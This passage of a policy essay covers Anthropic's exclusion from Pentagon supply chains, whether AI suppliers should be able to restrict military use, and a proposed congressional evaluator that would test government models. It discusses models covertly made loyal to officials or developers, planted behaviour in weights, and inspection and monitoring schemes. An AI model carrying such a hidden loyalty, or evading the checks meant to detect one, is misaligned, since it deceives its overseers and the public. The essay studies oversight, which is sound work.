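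On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. Morse based this forecast on only three cases, all major rulings that had favoured the executive and that the court had reversed since 2018.

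For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the FASCSA order doesn't cover the rest of the government. Contractors need to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could also affect other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants.

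### Whether a supplier should be able to say no

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the tools will work. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions, and it may well have been, but a commander who has to phone a company during an operation has given that company a part in the decision. People will also disagree about what a limit covers, such as how many Americans' records amount to mass surveillance.

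Anthropic said it accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It gave a different kind of reason for each limit. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which is a claim about its product, like the maximum load a manufacturer sets for a crane. A buyer may think such a limit too cautious but should want to know it. The objection to surveillance was more political. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still undermine democratic values.

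That argument has some force here, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what counts as lawful. A supplier's limit could obstruct a president who wanted to track opponents before seizing power. But it could also obstruct a lawful government, and Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies likely plotters themselves. It would be better for the legislature to write such limits into law, so that they bind every supplier's product and no company decides on exceptions.

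In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record shows only the two limits, and shows that the military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, or how he expected Anthropic to apply the two limits.

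### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. His January order shows what he wanted in the contracts with Google and xAI, but not the exact terms either company signed.

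OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's exclusion, so his opinion isn't strong evidence. A safety layer could restrict the military more than Anthropic's limits did, because software can block requests that a usage policy can only prohibit.

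An overseer comparing these contracts should therefore check whether the supplier can block a request, whether it can change the rules for blocking without the Pentagon's consent, and whether "any lawful use" refers to the law at signing or includes later changes. If it includes later changes and Congress weakened a surveillance law, the supplier's technology could be used for more surveillance even if nobody renegotiated the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier that could block requests would seem to pose a greater supply-chain risk than Anthropic did, whatever its contract permitted.

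### Commercial networks and foreign suppliers

The problem extends beyond suppliers of AI models. In a study for the British Foreign Office on future command systems, RAND found that critical command functions now rely on cloud services, satellites, communications networks and undersea cables. Many of these belong to companies that the armed forces don't control and whose interests may differ from theirs. RAND's researchers think that these dependencies, together with opaque automation and pressure to decide faster, may outweigh the benefits of more resilient command systems. A government that doubts whether its command system would survive an attack has a reason to strike first.

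They recommend that governments and companies agree in advance how to keep services running, share information and respond to incidents together. Such agreements would help most in a technical emergency. They would have helped the Pentagon and Anthropic less, because the two had exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months and understood each other's positions fairly well.

Allies that buy American systems have less leverage than the Pentagon. They can't use the Defense Production Act, and an American company must obey its own government even if that means breaking a promise to a foreign customer. If Washington ordered Palantir to withdraw a component from every version of Maven, NATO might have to remove it from its own version during a war, for reasons unrelated to NATO. The slowing of Starshield in Ukraine shows how much a cutoff can hurt even a country that runs its own command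 software.

RAND advises Britain and its allies to agree on common data standards and interfaces instead of requiring everyone to use the same platform. A country could then replace one foreign product without rebuilding everything connected to it. This would reduce lock-in, but only if another product were available. An ally should also ask for a copy that runs on its own computers, and train its own staff to maintain it. If access were cut off, that copy would keep working for a while but would receive no fixes for newly discovered flaws.

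### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Pentagon has good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president or the defence secretary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that nobody in the executive branch can be relied on to make the second check, because the officials who would order it work for the person the hidden loyalty would serve.

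The executive branch has great influence over AI companies because it buys their products, licenses exports of the chips they depend on, enforces antitrust law and decides which software is secure enough for its agencies. A company whose business depends on officials' approval might make its model loyal to them without being asked.

The Foundation's historical example is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional.

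The Anthropic dispute is stronger evidence of the government's influence. Several agencies began dropping Anthropic's products the day Trump told them to, and the company estimated that enforcing the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. (The Foundation supported Anthropic in the Washington case.) But the government used this influence openly, to try to remove limits from a contract. There is no public evidence that any official has asked a company for a secret loyalty, and Anthropic refused even the open demand, though a smaller company might have given in.

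The Foundation proposes that Congress create an evaluator, either inside GAO or as a new body with similar protection from the executive. It would have a legal right to test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions, to check whether they put the law above any official. It would report its findings to Congress and publish what it could. Companies might welcome this, because a company pressed to plant a loyalty in a model could truthfully reply that inspectors would probably find it.

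The Foundation overstates one point when it says that every institution able to evaluate these models belongs to the executive branch. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models, as its July incident showed. But it has no right to inspect what runs on the Pentagon's secret networks, so it can't provide the outside inspection that is missing.

### Secrecy, expertise and influence

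Secrecy makes inspection harder but does not prevent it, since GAO already has staff with security clearances and writes classified reports. The evaluator would have to test the exact model that the military runs, along with its standing instructions. The Foundation suggests that independent researchers begin with commercial models, which makes sense for congressional offices because they mostly use those. Testing commercial models would reveal less about command systems, because Claude Gov had different safeguards and looser terms than commercial Claude, and somebody could plant a loyalty in the government version alone.

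Finding qualified staff would be harder. Engineers who can search a model's weights for planted behaviour earn far more at AI companies than at GAO. GAO relied on the Army's own testers for the technical findings in its report on NGC2. If the new evaluator also relied on the Pentagon's tests, its assessments would have the same gaps it was meant to correct.

Inspectors might also gain influence over the models. The Foundation admits that the access needed to verify a model would also let someone shape it. Congress could require inspectors to work on a copy, so that they couldn't alter the original, and the developer could compare the model's fingerprint before and after the inspection. This would prevent tampering, but inspectors could still influence later models, because a company that feared a bad report would train its next model to please them. Inspectors controlled by one party might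 mark a model down for political opinions. To limit this, Congress could define disloyalty narrowly, as covertly favouring a person or group over the law, and let each party's leaders nominate some of the inspectors.

A GAO evaluator could tell Congress that a model was disloyal, but it probably couldn't order the Pentagon to switch the model off. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove that official. Congress would have to cut off funding or pass a law, and a majority loyal to the president might do neither.

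RAND judged shared research, joint experiments and common standards more feasible than independent oversight mechanisms. But it was mainly considering how states could reduce risks between them, where independent oversight would require each state to admit foreign inspectors. That is much harder to arrange than an inspection by Congress of a department it funds.

### What defence legislation requires

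The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy for protecting AI against threats such as tampering and prompt injection, draw up security requirements for companies that supply AI, and set up a team to assess the models it uses. These are sensible measures against hackers and careless suppliers, but they don't answer the Foundation's objection, because the defence secretary is responsible for carrying them out.

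Legislation for fiscal 2027 should be judged the same way, by whether it gives anyone outside the executive branch a right to test the models. Requiring the Pentagon to report on its own tests would not give outsiders that right. Congress could also make funding depend on an outside test, much as its 2025 draft bill tied NGC2's funds to proof of performance.

### Documents to demand

Until such an evaluator exists, a congressional committee or a parliamentary one elsewhere can still ask for papers. These would be the most useful:

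- **Every contract in the chain.** The Pentagon obtained Claude through other companies' platforms, so its contract with the main supplier may not contain the terms that the model's maker imposed.
- **A list of who can change, reach or stop the system.** It should name each person's employer, and the country whose government could give that employer orders.
- **A log of refusals and exceptions.** For each refused task, it should record the model version, the cause and who resolved it. It should also include every request to a supplier for permission to exceed a limit.
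- **The exit plan.** The important part is the date when staff last rehearsed it and how long they took to replace the supplier.
- **Officials' requests about how a model should behave, with the supplier's replies.** The executive will resist handing these over more than anything else on the list. The committee should ask the supplier for its copies too and compare the two sets.
- **Complete test reports.** They should state who chose the tests and what the testers weren't allowed to see.
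- **Any decision to exclude a supplier, with the evidence and the alternatives considered.** Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic didn't describe any less drastic measures that the Pentagon had considered, and Anthropic saw Michael's memo only after it had sued.
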